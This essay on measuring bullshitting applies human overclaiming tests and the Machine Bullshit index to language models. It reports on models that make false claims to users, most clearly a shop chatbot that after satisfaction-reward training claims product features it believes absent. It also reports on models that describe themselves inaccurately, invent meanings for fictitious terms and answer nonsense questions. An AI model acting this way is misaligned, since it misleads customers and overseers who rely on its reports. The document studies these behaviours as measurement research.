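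Two further experiments by Paulhus and colleagues showed that overclaiming also depends on the situation. In one, 239 students rated a shorter list. Some had a cover note warning that certain items did not exist, while the others had one saying that certain items were very difficult. The warned students claimed less. The groups are not quite comparable, because the analysis left out warned students who had not noticed the warning, which removed inattentive people from only one group. More narcissistic students overclaimed more with or without the warning. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they had seen a warning, apparently whether or not they had received one.

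In the other experiment, 76 students first answered honestly and then answered a second version while trying to make the best possible impression. They all knew that some items were fictitious, yet they overclaimed clearly more the second time. Some of those extra claims were presumably deliberate, since the same people had claimed less knowledge a few minutes before.

A high bias score can therefore come from someone who too easily feels they recognize things or from someone who is showing off. The effect of the warning doesn't settle which is more common, because the warning could have made show-offs afraid of embarrassment or made sincere people search their memories more carefully.

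### Three invented concepts in a mathematics survey

*Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) studied overclaiming in more than 40,000 teenagers from nine English-speaking countries. It used data from the 2012 Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), an international survey of school pupils. The survey asked pupils how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, three of which were fictitious. *Serious Scholarly Research on B.S* (Forster, 2019) lists these three as "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

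Boys overclaimed more than girls, and pupils from rich families more than those from poor ones, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Who are the world's biggest bullshitters* (2019). Pupils in Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland overclaimed least. Jerrim and colleagues also found that overclaimers were overconfident and believed they worked hard, persevered at tasks and were popular.

A sample this large is good for comparing groups, but it doesn't show why an individual pupil ticked a box. Claiming to know "proper number" could easily be an honest mistake, because it sounds like "proper fraction", which pupils do learn about. Boys might overclaim more because they care less about the truth, or because they remember their lessons less clearly.

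The findings about hard work and popularity have a similar weakness, because pupils rated themselves on both. A pupil who gives high ratings to everything would appear to be an overclaimer, but also hard-working and popular. Paulhus and colleagues had tested for this habit in their pilot by reversing the rating scale for one category of terms. The reversal did not change that category's correlations with the others, which is reassuring, but the pilot was small and covered only familiarity ratings.

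### Having to explain why Jim quit

The psychologist John Petrocelli varied the circumstances in which people gave their opinions. In Science Trends' *Communicative Climate Change*, he illustrates bullshitting with the sentence "Pluto is a planet". Saying it without caring whether it is true is bullshitting, but saying it after looking at the definition of a planet and some of the astronomy is not. Because the words are the same either way, Petrocelli asked people about their regard for evidence instead of scoring what they wrote.

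His first experiment, published in 2018, had 594 participants on Mechanical Turk. They read about a man called Jim who was running for his city council and leading in some polls, but pulled out a month before the election (Schley, 2018, *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*). Participants could list five reasons why he might have done so.

*The results are in from the first study* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a study in which Petrocelli varied three things. He gave half the participants 13 facts about Jim beforehand, for example that Jim liked to be admired. He told half that they did not have to give any reasons. He also told half that the judges who would score their answers knew Jim extremely well. Afterwards, participants rated how concerned they had been with genuine evidence and established knowledge when they wrote each reason, and Petrocelli treated low concern as bullshitting.

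Participants admitted to more bullshitting when they had no facts about Jim, when they felt obliged to give an opinion and when the judges did not know him. The obligation had a stronger effect than the judges' knowledge. Uninformed participants who felt they had to answer bullshitted a lot even when they knew the judges were better informed, but those who were free to say nothing bullshitted less when the judges were well informed.

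The second experiment tested whether people bullshit more when they expect to get away with it. According to Poynter (2018), 234 psychology undergraduates justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group heard nothing about an audience. The others expected a sociology professor with expertise in these issues to read their answers, and Petrocelli told each of them that the professor agreed with them, disagreed or had not revealed a view. Students admitted to the most bullshitting when they had heard nothing about an audience or expected a professor who agreed with them, and to the least when they expected one who disagreed.

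Because Petrocelli assigned the conditions, he could show that pressure and audience caused the differences in the ratings. The ratings are also closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit than anything in the Bullshitting Frequency Scale, because they concern regard for evidence. But they are self-reports, and Jarrett regrets the lack of any objective marker of bullshitting. A student who expects a hostile professor may think harder about the evidence, or may just be less willing to admit ignoring it.

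Another problem with the story about Jim is that participants were giving *possible* reasons for his decision. Someone who knows nothing about Jim is being honest if they offer a few guesses and then report that the guesses were not based on evidence.

The effect of the audience may also depend on the speaker's power. In Connolly's 2022 thesis from Petrocelli's university, *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*, 208 students answered questions and then rated their own bullshitting. Expecting to have to justify their answers reduced bullshitting among students in the control group. It made no difference to students in a condition meant to give them the power of an expert, and students with legitimate power, which comes from holding a position of authority, bullshitted more. An earlier study by Connolly and Petrocelli found almost the reverse, with accountability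 reducing bullshitting only in people with high power. I would therefore be cautious about any general rule that people bullshit less when they may be challenged.

### Explaining something that does not exist

*Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, 2021) measures how well people bullshit. People write explanations of fictitious concepts, and others rate how accurate and satisfying each explanation seems. Because the concepts don't exist, the accuracy rating measures how plausible the explanation sounds. Across two studies with 1,017 participants, better bullshitters tended to be more intelligent, and readers also judged them to be more intelligent. Turpin and colleagues suggest that bullshitting well is an efficient way to impress others and an honest signal of intelligence.

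Janičík and Čavojová used the same task in their Slovak study. Participants explained "subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance". Six students rated each person's explanations, and the researchers discarded the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. Each person's score was the rating of their best explanation. Scores correlated at .35 with verbal ability and at .87 with how intelligent the writer seemed. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same students gave both ratings and may hardly have separated them.

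This task tests skill at bullshitting. It asks for an explanation, so writing one mainly shows that the person followed the instructions. Janičík and Čavojová also excluded 43 people who wrote nothing or nonsense, about a tenth of those who had passed the earlier checks. Some of them may have refused to make something up, and those people would be the most important to keep in a study of willingness to bullshit.

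Scales of bullshit receptivity, such as the one in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne et al., 2015), measure how receptive people are to bullshit rather than whether they produce it, so they do not help identify people who claim knowledge they lack.

### Whether the measures agree

If all these instruments measured a single tendency to bullshit, their scores should agree, but the evidence for this convergent validity is thin.

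The best support comes from Littrell and colleagues, who gave participants both their frequency scale and versions of the Over-Claiming Questionnaire. With evasive bullshitting held constant, persuasive bullshitting correlated with overclaiming at .20 in their first study and .26 in their third. Without that control, the correlations were .23 and .18. These correlations are small, and the overclaiming score itself has a problem.

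In the third study, participants rated 12 real political terms and six fictitious ones. Littrell and colleagues calculated overclaiming as the false-alarm rate minus the hit rate. The table shows the resulting scores for Ana, Ben and a third person, Carla, who claims to know half of the real terms and a tenth of the fictitious ones.

| Person | H | F | d′ | c | F − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 | −.60 |
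| Ben | .90 | .50 | 1.28 | −.64 | −.40 |
| Carla | .50 | .10 | 1.28 | .64 | −.40 |

Ben claims five times as many of the fictitious terms as Carla, yet they get the same overclaiming score. The subtraction measures how badly a person tells real terms from fictitious ones, but it is a poor measure of how readily they claim to know things. Paulhus and colleagues cite a 1992 study that did the same subtraction in reverse to measure how many authors people knew. The average score in Littrell and colleagues' first study was −.39, which suggests that they used the same formula in that study.

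Poor discrimination could produce much of the correlation on its own. In the third study, people who reported more persuasive bullshitting scored lower on cognitive ability (−.31). In Paulhus and colleagues' data, people with higher IQs were better at telling real terms from fictitious ones (.52). If cognitive ability were the only link between persuasive bullshitting and the subtraction score, their correlation would be about .31 × .52, or .16. It was actually .18 before controlling for evasive bullshitting. This check is rough because the tests and samples differed, but it leaves little of the correlation to be explained by a readiness to overclaim.

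The first study has a better figure, based on the raw number of fictitious terms that people claimed to know. This number correlated with persuasive bullshitting at .30, or .24 with evasive bullshitting held constant. It still mixes knowledge with readiness to claim it, but at least Ben would score higher than Carla.

Littrell and colleagues also tried a harder task in the third study. Participants read ten political propositions, three of them fictitious, and said whether they agreed, disagreed or did not know enough to have an opinion. Anyone who took a side had to write their reasons. Scores on this task correlated with persuasive bullshitting at .15, but they were again calculated as false alarms minus hits.

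Janičík and Čavojová found no such link. Their participants rated six real terms and four fictitious ones. For each person, the researchers calculated the total familiarity claimed with the fictitious terms and a bias score based on c, which they call overclaiming. The paper's methods section describes high overclaiming scores as less claiming, but its results section describes them as more. The methods section must be right, because the score correlates at −.82 with claimed familiarity with the fictitious terms. The table below reverses the score's sign so that a high score always means more claiming.

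| | Persuasive frequency | Evasive frequency | Claimed familiarity with fictitious terms | Overclaiming (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive frequency | .66 | | | |
| Claimed familiarity with fictitious terms | .09 | .02 | | |
| Overclaiming (sign reversed) | .03 | .01 | .82 | |
| Ability to bullshit | .00 | .05 | .11 | .17 |

Reversing the signs doesn't affect the main result, since −.03 and −.01 are as close to zero as .03 and .01. But it changes the result for narcissism, whose printed correlation with overclaiming is −.18. That would mean that narcissists overclaim less. With the sign reversed, they overclaim more, as Paulhus and colleagues had found.

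The only two large correlations in the table are between halves of the same questionnaire and between scores based on the same ratings. No correlation between different methods exceeds .17. A person's score therefore depends much more on which kind of test they take than on any general tendency to bullshit.

Janičík and Čavojová suggest that their choice of overclaiming task may explain why they did not replicate the earlier link. The task was coarse, since with four fictitious terms the false-alarm rate can take only five values, and nearly a quarter of participants claimed to know none of them. The formula for c does not work at a rate of zero, where z is minus infinity, so researchers have to adjust such rates first. Coarse scores weaken correlations. But the simpler familiarity score, which does not need this formula, correlated with persuasive bullshitting at only .09, compared with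 .30 for the count in Littrell and colleagues' first study. That gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

We should expect some disagreement between the tests, since people who are good at bullshitting may rarely do it, and people who overclaim sincerely won't report stretching the truth because they don't think they have. Each test may measure something real, but evidence that one is valid can't be used to support another.

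A language model that claims to know a fictitious term has overclaimed, but this does not show that it would also exaggerate to win someone over or dodge an awkward question. The explanation task would be a particularly poor choice, since language models write fluently about almost anything. For Petrocelli's ratings, the model would have to rate its own regard for evidence, and those ratings could be as unreliable as the answers being rated.

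None of the tests measures what the speaker believes. The researcher knows that a fictitious term does not exist, but not why someone claimed to know it. A pupil who ticks "declarative fraction" may misremember it from a lesson, may know that he has never heard of it, or may have ticked the box without thinking. To tell these apart, the researcher would need a separate estimate of what the pupil believes, ideally from a situation in which he has no reason to impress anyone. Paulhus and colleagues came closest when they asked students to answer first honestly and then in a way meant to impress. But the two versions contained different items, so they could not compare a student's honest and impressive answers to the same item.

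## Giving the human tests to language models

On the Bullshitting Frequency Scale, respondents rate how often they stretch the truth. People answer from memory, though imperfectly. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so if it answers "rarely", it is not recalling past instances. Its answer could still be informative, because training might give a model some accurate information about its own habits, much as people know they are left-handed without recalling each time they picked up a pen. But developers also train chatbots to present themselves as honest and helpful, and a model that had learned only this description would also answer "rarely".

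To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's answers with its behaviour. No published study appears to have given the Bullshitting Frequency Scale to a language model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes the categories of persuasive and evasive bullshit from Littrell and colleagues, but applies them to text that models write. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires on other traits.

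### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Many researchers have given models human personality tests and found that the scores predict behaviour poorly. This could mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, or only that human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. To separate these explanations, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with users to please them. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their answers formed five factors, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93.

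Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three language models rated all of them. The human ratings correlated with the three models' ratings at .51 on average, so the raters were picking up real differences between the tested models. The human ratings correlated with the tested models' descriptions of themselves at only .09.

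Human raters judged guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −.14 with the models' own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, though models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words than the others (.12). With only 25 models, the correlations for single traits are imprecise. The 95% interval for boldness, for example, runs from −.33 to .47, so a moderate correlation is possible.

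Question format also affected the models' answers. Contreras tested the same tendencies using both agree-or-disagree statements and short scenarios with four choices. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. A model could therefore look like a frequent bullshitter on the Bullshitting Frequency Scale and unusually honest on Littrell and colleagues' four social stories only because the format changed.

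Models also often agree with statements that contradict each other, according to the review of earlier work in *ActTraitBench* (2026). Careful researchers guard against this by wording about half of a questionnaire's items in the opposite direction, as Contreras did, but all twelve items of the Bullshitting Frequency Scale are worded in the same direction. A model that tends to choose high numbers would score as a bullshitter and one trained to deny faults would score as honest, and Cronbach's alpha could be excellent in both cases.

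Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, got better results by asking models about a specific task. For example, they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy, which is going along with other people's opinions. For each model, they ran about 54 trials with different settings and calculated whether its answers and behaviour varied together.

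The honesty task tested whether models report their confidence reliably at two stages. Models' attitudes to reporting confidence reliably correlated with their behaviour at .67 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and at .53 when they were in separate ones. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07. Kocielnik and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, so the earlier agreement came from the model following text already in the conversation. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

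The honesty result is mildly encouraging for adapting the Bullshitting Frequency Scale. However, reporting confidence consistently is a narrow skill, and many of the scale's items concern social motives, such as wanting to impress people or fit in. Those are closer to sycophancy, where the questionnaire failed.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that many studies comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour use behavioural tasks that nobody has validated, or tasks so similar to a questionnaire that they barely measure behaviour. A low correlation may therefore be partly due to the task. Even so, I see no reason to treat a model's score on the Bullshitting Frequency Scale as an estimate of how often it bullshits.

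### Concepts that do not exist

Tests that use fictitious terms are more promising because they do not rely on a model's account of itself. Speed (2023) made the first attempt in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, which included the Over-Claiming Questionnaire in a set of psychological tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Speed hoped it would detect the model's tendency to make things up, but GPT-3.5 got a perfect score on each of the first two days, and Speed dropped the questionnaire.

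GPT-3.5 did make things up, so its perfect scores need explaining. It may have seen the questionnaire in training, though Speed thought this unlikely to matter much. Another possible explanation is that asking how familiar a term is comes close to asking whether it exists, and models answer that question much better than others.

The evidence for the second explanation comes from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test with 62,411 nonexistent concepts. Jung and Gonen invented terms by taking real ones from medicine, science or law and replacing half the words in each with words from other terms or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They invented events and titles by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

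They then searched for all 109,573 candidates in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They also had a model with web search look up 2,260 of the remaining concepts. It flagged 4.6% as real, but leaving these out barely changed the results. Two people who rated a sample found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but found the invented events and titles more generic than real ones.

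Jung and Gonen asked directly whether each concept existed. In other questions, they assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. Another language model judged whether each answer showed enough doubt, and they counted any answer that did not as a hallucination.

Jung and Gonen ran six small models on the full set. On average, the models treated 16.2% of the concepts as real when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. The rate varied widely between models. Averaged over the four basic questions, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen tested the remaining 17 models on smaller sets. The table gives results for some of the 23 models on 1,060 invented terms.

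| Percentage of invented terms treated as real | Whether it exists | What it means | When it originated | Where it was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the terms, about twice the rate of the 8B version. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about half as often as the ordinary version on medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model. These models had no web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often recognise an invented concept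 because the search finds nothing.

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 67 of the 1,060 terms as real when asked whether they existed, and 441 when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least 374 terms that it did not treat as real when asked whether they existed. This is close to the item-by-item comparison that Paulhus and colleagues could not make with their students.

The model may not have known that these terms were fictitious when it explained them. A model could get a low score on the existence question by doubting every unfamiliar term, including real ones. Models also choose their words partly at random, so some of the 374 might have come out differently on a second attempt. The gap still shows that a model's false-alarm rate depends on the question, and that the familiarity ratings used with people are probably the easiest version for a model to pass.

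### Rare concepts and real ones

Testing models on invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", is useful only if the results help predict how they respond to real ones. Jung and Gonen repeated the questions with rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in their document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained, by expressing doubt or declining to answer, across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at .78 with abstention on rare concepts, but at only .31 with abstention on common ones.

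The models also abstained in a similar mix of ways on invented and rare concepts, by admitting ignorance, suggesting another term or guessing from the parts of the name. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said that the question did not apply, for instance because the concept had no particular date. The correlation suggests that a model which invents meanings for fictitious medical terms is more likely to bluff about obscure diseases, though it does not mean that models abstain equally often on invented and rare concepts.

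Abstentions also sometimes contained false information. Jung and Gonen found it in 17.2% of the 64 they checked by hand. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral 7B said that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Jung and Gonen marked this as a hallucination.

### Questions that make no sense

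Peter Gostev created BullshitBench, which combines real terms into questions with no sensible answer. According to Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, the second version has 100 such questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense.

In a talk for AI Engineer, Gostev showed the difference between clear and partial pushback. One model answered a nonsense question with "You can't meaningfully measure this." Google's Gemini agreed that the question, strictly speaking, made little sense, but then described the two things in it as "strong proxy variables" for engineering culture and code quality. A partial objection like this is useful evidence because the model stated the relevant fact and, in the next sentence, still gave an answer that didn't take it into account.

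Arena's results cover 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which clearly pushed back on between 2% and 91% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and the best model from outside Anthropic, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, reached 78%. OpenAI's scores rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also reached 48%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 37%. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

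Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the score worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so extra effort goes into building an answer rather than checking the question. Jung and Gonen's results only partly fit this explanation. Their reasoning models invented more than most of the others, but GPT-OSS 20B invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

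In *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that uses 8,000 of the benchmark's responses, Ashita Orbis argues that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of answering. A model that notices the problem but tries to be helpful gets less credit than one that flatly refuses. This is a fair criticism. All 100 questions are also nonsense, so a model that objected to every question, sensible or not, would get full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the top scorer and one of the three judges, whereas Contreras did not let any judge rate models from its own developer.

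### Calculating sensitivity and bias for a model

To fix a test that rewards constant objection, researchers can include real items and calculate d′ and c, as Paulhus and colleagues did with people. If a model answers a question about an item as though it knew the item, that counts as a claim to know it.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) provides suitable numbers for a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model gave confident answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that does not exist. It refused to answer only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, which is one question. So the hit rate H is 149/150, or .993, and the false-alarm rate F is 76/110, or .691. This gives

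d′ = 2.475 − 0.498 = 1.98

c = −(2.475 + 0.498) / 2 = −1.49

The model can tell ordinary questions from those with a false premise better than its false-alarm rate alone suggests. Its d′ is higher than that of Ana, the careful respondent in the earlier example, who claimed to know only 20% of the fictitious terms. But the model has an extreme bias toward answering. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold (c = 0), it would have answered 84% of the ordinary questions and only 16% of those with a false premise.

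These figures are tentative. If the model had refused three of the ordinary questions instead of one, d′ would be 1.56 and c would be −1.28. The ordinary questions may also have differed from the others in more than having a true premise. A better test would ask the same questions about invented terms and rare real ones, which models often hesitate over.

Such data could explain the gap between Jung and Gonen's existence and meaning questions. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, F rose from 6.3% on the existence question to 41.6% on the meaning question, which raises z(F) by 1.32. If the wording changed only the threshold, z(H) would also rise by 1.32, so a hit rate of 80% on the existence question would become about 98% on the meaning question. A smaller rise would mean that the wording also made the model worse at telling real terms from invented ones. Bias does matter in this test, since the three models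 that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### Three ways to produce a false alarm

The two scores describe a pattern of answers, but they do not show why a model accepted a particular fictitious term. Indifference to truth is only one of three main possible reasons.

The model may have mistaken the term for a real one. Jung and Gonen found that models were somewhat more likely to hallucinate about invented concepts that resembled a real one or sounded more natural, with correlations of about .2. Sometimes a model answered about a similar concept without saying so. For example, one model that was asked about "deathinducing excitation" described the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. A model that mistakes one term for another may be sincere but wrong, like the pupil who confuses "proper number" with "proper fraction".

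The model may instead be guessing because training rewarded guesses. Jung and Gonen cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the view that training encourages models to answer when they are uncertain instead of admitting that they don't know. For example, if a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better strategy. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − (0.9 × 3), or −2.6 points. Guessing would then be better than admitting ignorance only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

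The model may instead be indifferent to truth, producing whatever sounds like a good explanation whether or not it has any information about the term. On a fictitious term, this looks the same as guessing, since no answer is correct. On a rare real term, a guessing model picks the answer that seems most likely to be true, so it should be right more often than equally fluent alternatives, while an indifferent model should have no such advantage. Guessing is therefore only partly indifferent, because the decision to answer may not depend on what the model takes to be true, but the content of the answer still does.

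Researchers can test for mistaken recognition by making the fictitious items progressively less convincing. If a model's false alarms come from mistaken recognition, they should become rare as invented terms stop resembling real ones. A model that explains an absurd term as readily as a plausible one has probably not mistaken it for a real one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) varied the wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions in a similar way, measuring d′ and c separately for plausible alternatives, answers that were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and answers from an unrelated field.

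### Varying the audience and the penalty

In Petrocelli's experiments, people's bullshitting depended on who would read their answers and whether they had to answer, which suggests another control. Jung and Gonen varied their questions but not the reader or the penalty for a mistake. A researcher could ask a model about the same real and fictitious terms several times, describing the reader as a beginner, a specialist in the field or nobody in particular. In half of the conversations, the instructions would add that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" loses none.

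The instructions should not mention that some terms are fictitious, because students claimed to know less when Paulhus and colleagues warned them about this. Each trial also needs its own conversation, because Kocielnik and colleagues showed that earlier text easily changes what a model does. The test must include real terms too, because an instruction about penalties may make a model decline more questions of every kind, which would lower its false alarms regardless of what it knows about the terms.

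If the penalty cuts false alarms sharply while the model still answers most questions about rare real terms, the model must have had some information that distinguished real terms from invented ones, and it was not fully using that information before. This would be evidence against mistaken recognition, at least for the terms it stopped explaining, and in favour of a habit of guessing. If false alarms barely change, the model may be firmly mistaken, may have no information about the terms, or may have failed to act on the instruction because no one will actually take points away from it.

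Varying the audience tests more directly whether a model is trying to impress. A model that bluffs when it can get away with it has a reason to explain fewer fictitious terms to a specialist than to a beginner, while a sincerely mistaken model does not. But training could also have made a guessing model more careful with specialists, if expert raters caught more of its errors. Fewer false alarms would not rule out bullshitting either, because Frankfurt's bullshitter also pays attention to the facts when they affect whether he will be caught.

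## Correlating a model's claims with its beliefs

The human tests don't separately estimate what the speaker believes, but researchers can estimate a language model's beliefs from its answer probabilities. In *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues used such estimates to create the Bullshit Index, which measures how weakly a model's claims correlate with its beliefs. Honest speakers and liars both base their claims on what they believe, so both should score low, while a speaker who doesn't care about the truth should score high.

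### How the index works

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has an OLED screen. To estimate what the chatbot believes, Liang and colleagues separately ask it whether the television has this feature and tell it to reply "1" for yes or "2" for no. The belief, p, is the probability the chatbot gives to "1" as the first thing it writes.

The claim, y, is 1 if the chatbot told the customer that the television has the feature, and 0 if it said that it doesn't. Another language model reads the chatbot's answer and decides which it was. Liang and colleagues collect p and y for many products and calculate the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation for cases where one of the two measures has only two values:

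r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

BI = 1 − |r|

μ₁ is the average belief about products that the chatbot said have the feature, and μ₀ is the average for those it said lack it. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are positive.

In an example with ten products, five have the feature and five don't. The chatbot's belief is .9 for each product that has it and .1 for each that doesn't, so σ is .4. If the chatbot is honest, it claims the feature only for the five products that have it. Then μ₁ is .9, μ₀ is .1 and q is .5, so r = (.8 / .4) × .5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it always says the opposite of what it believes, r is −1 and the index is again 0. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to distinguish these two cases. If the chatbot tossed a coin to decide each claim for a large number of products, r would be close to 0 and the index close to 1.

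The index does not measure accuracy. A chatbot that was wrong about all ten products but faithfully reported its beliefs would also score 0, which is consistent with Frankfurt's account.

The belief question forces the model to choose yes or no even if it has no information about the feature, so p may then reflect little more than a tendency to favour one answer. The judge sorts claims into three groups (has the feature, lacks it, uncertain), but the formula allows only two. Liang and colleagues don't say in the paper whether they left out the uncertain answers or counted them as denials.

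It is also unclear how well such probabilities represent belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. Liang and colleagues trained models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the belief estimates for those models may be less dependable.

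### Training a shop assistant to please customers

Liang and colleagues used the index to study what happens when developers train a model to satisfy customers. They started with 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a chatbot helps someone choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the chatbot also has a list of features. For each scenario, they wrote three versions of the list, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature.

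They ran these 3,600 scenarios on two Llama models, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b.

| What the list showed | Claimed the feature, before → after | Uncertain, before → after | Denied the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
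| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from .575 to .269 for the list and Llama-3-8b's claims. Liang and colleagues calculated the Bullshit Index on the original 1,200 scenarios and found that it rose by .285 (95% interval .216 to .355).

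The two kinds of unjustified claim fit different profiles. When the list had no entry for the feature, the model had no record of the truth, which fits profile (d), although it could sometimes guess from other features. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the model had access to the relevant fact, so a false claim fits profile (b) or (c), unless the model misread the list.

Liang and colleagues report that training increased false claims more when the truth was unknown, but this depends on whether the increase is measured in odds or percentages. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold when the truth was unknown because there was no entry, and 16-fold when the product lacked the feature. The percentage of false claims rose fourfold when there was no entry and nearly sixfold when the product lacked the feature.

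They conclude that training left the model more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The belief estimates support the claim that confusion wasn't the main problem. After training, the model often claimed features that it rated unlikely when asked separately, so RLHF doesn't seem to have simply led it to believe that the products were better.

The facts still affected the model's claims, so "uncommitted" is too strong if it means that they stopped mattering. The signal detection scores used earlier for fictitious terms can be applied here if the hit rate is the share of products with the feature for which the model claimed it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of products without the feature for which the model claimed it. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.34 to 1.55, and bias (c) went from .02 to −1.24. The model's claims became less sensitive to the facts, but the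 larger change was in how readily it claimed the feature. It still denied the feature about 21 times as often when the product lacked it as when the product had it.

DeVilling argues that a system is already bullshitting if its reward function is indifferent to truth. In this experiment, the reward was for satisfaction, yet the model's claims still depended partly on the truth. Researchers therefore still need to test what a model does, even when they know how developers rewarded it.

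The project page for *Machine Bullshit* suggests that the timing of feedback contributes to the problem. People who rate a conversation straight away have to guess how the purchase will turn out, which gives the model an incentive to make them optimistic. In earlier work, Liang and other colleagues greatly reduced the problem by simulating the outcome before asking for feedback.

### Sellers who rarely say no

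Most liars misrepresent only some of their beliefs. A seller, for example, wants to hide a product's faults but has no reason to hide its strengths. This selective lying is a problem for the index.

In the ten-product example, a seller might claim the feature for all five products that have it and for four of the five that don't. The average belief behind the nine positive claims is (5 × .9 + 4 × .1) / 9, or .544. The belief behind the one denial is .1, and q is .9. So r = (.444 / .4) × .3 = .33, and the index is .67.

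This seller might be choosing his lies carefully, admitting the one missing feature that the customer would notice on opening the box and lying about the four that would take months to discover. He has to keep track of the facts to do this, so on Frankfurt's account he is a liar. Yet his score is closer to a coin-tosser's than to a consistent liar's.

Another seller might say yes about nine of ten products out of habit and no about the other for no particular reason. If he happens to say no about a product that lacks the feature, he also scores .67. If he says no about one that has the feature, r is −.33 and he scores .67 again.

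| Products for which the seller claims the feature | r | BI |
|---|---|---|
| The five that have it | 1 | 0 |
| The five that lack it | −1 | 0 |
| All except one that lacks it | .33 | .67 |
| All except one that has it | −.33 | .67 |
| All ten | Undefined | Undefined |

The last seller has no score because μ₀ can't be calculated without denials. He might be lying about five products, or he might never have thought about any of them.

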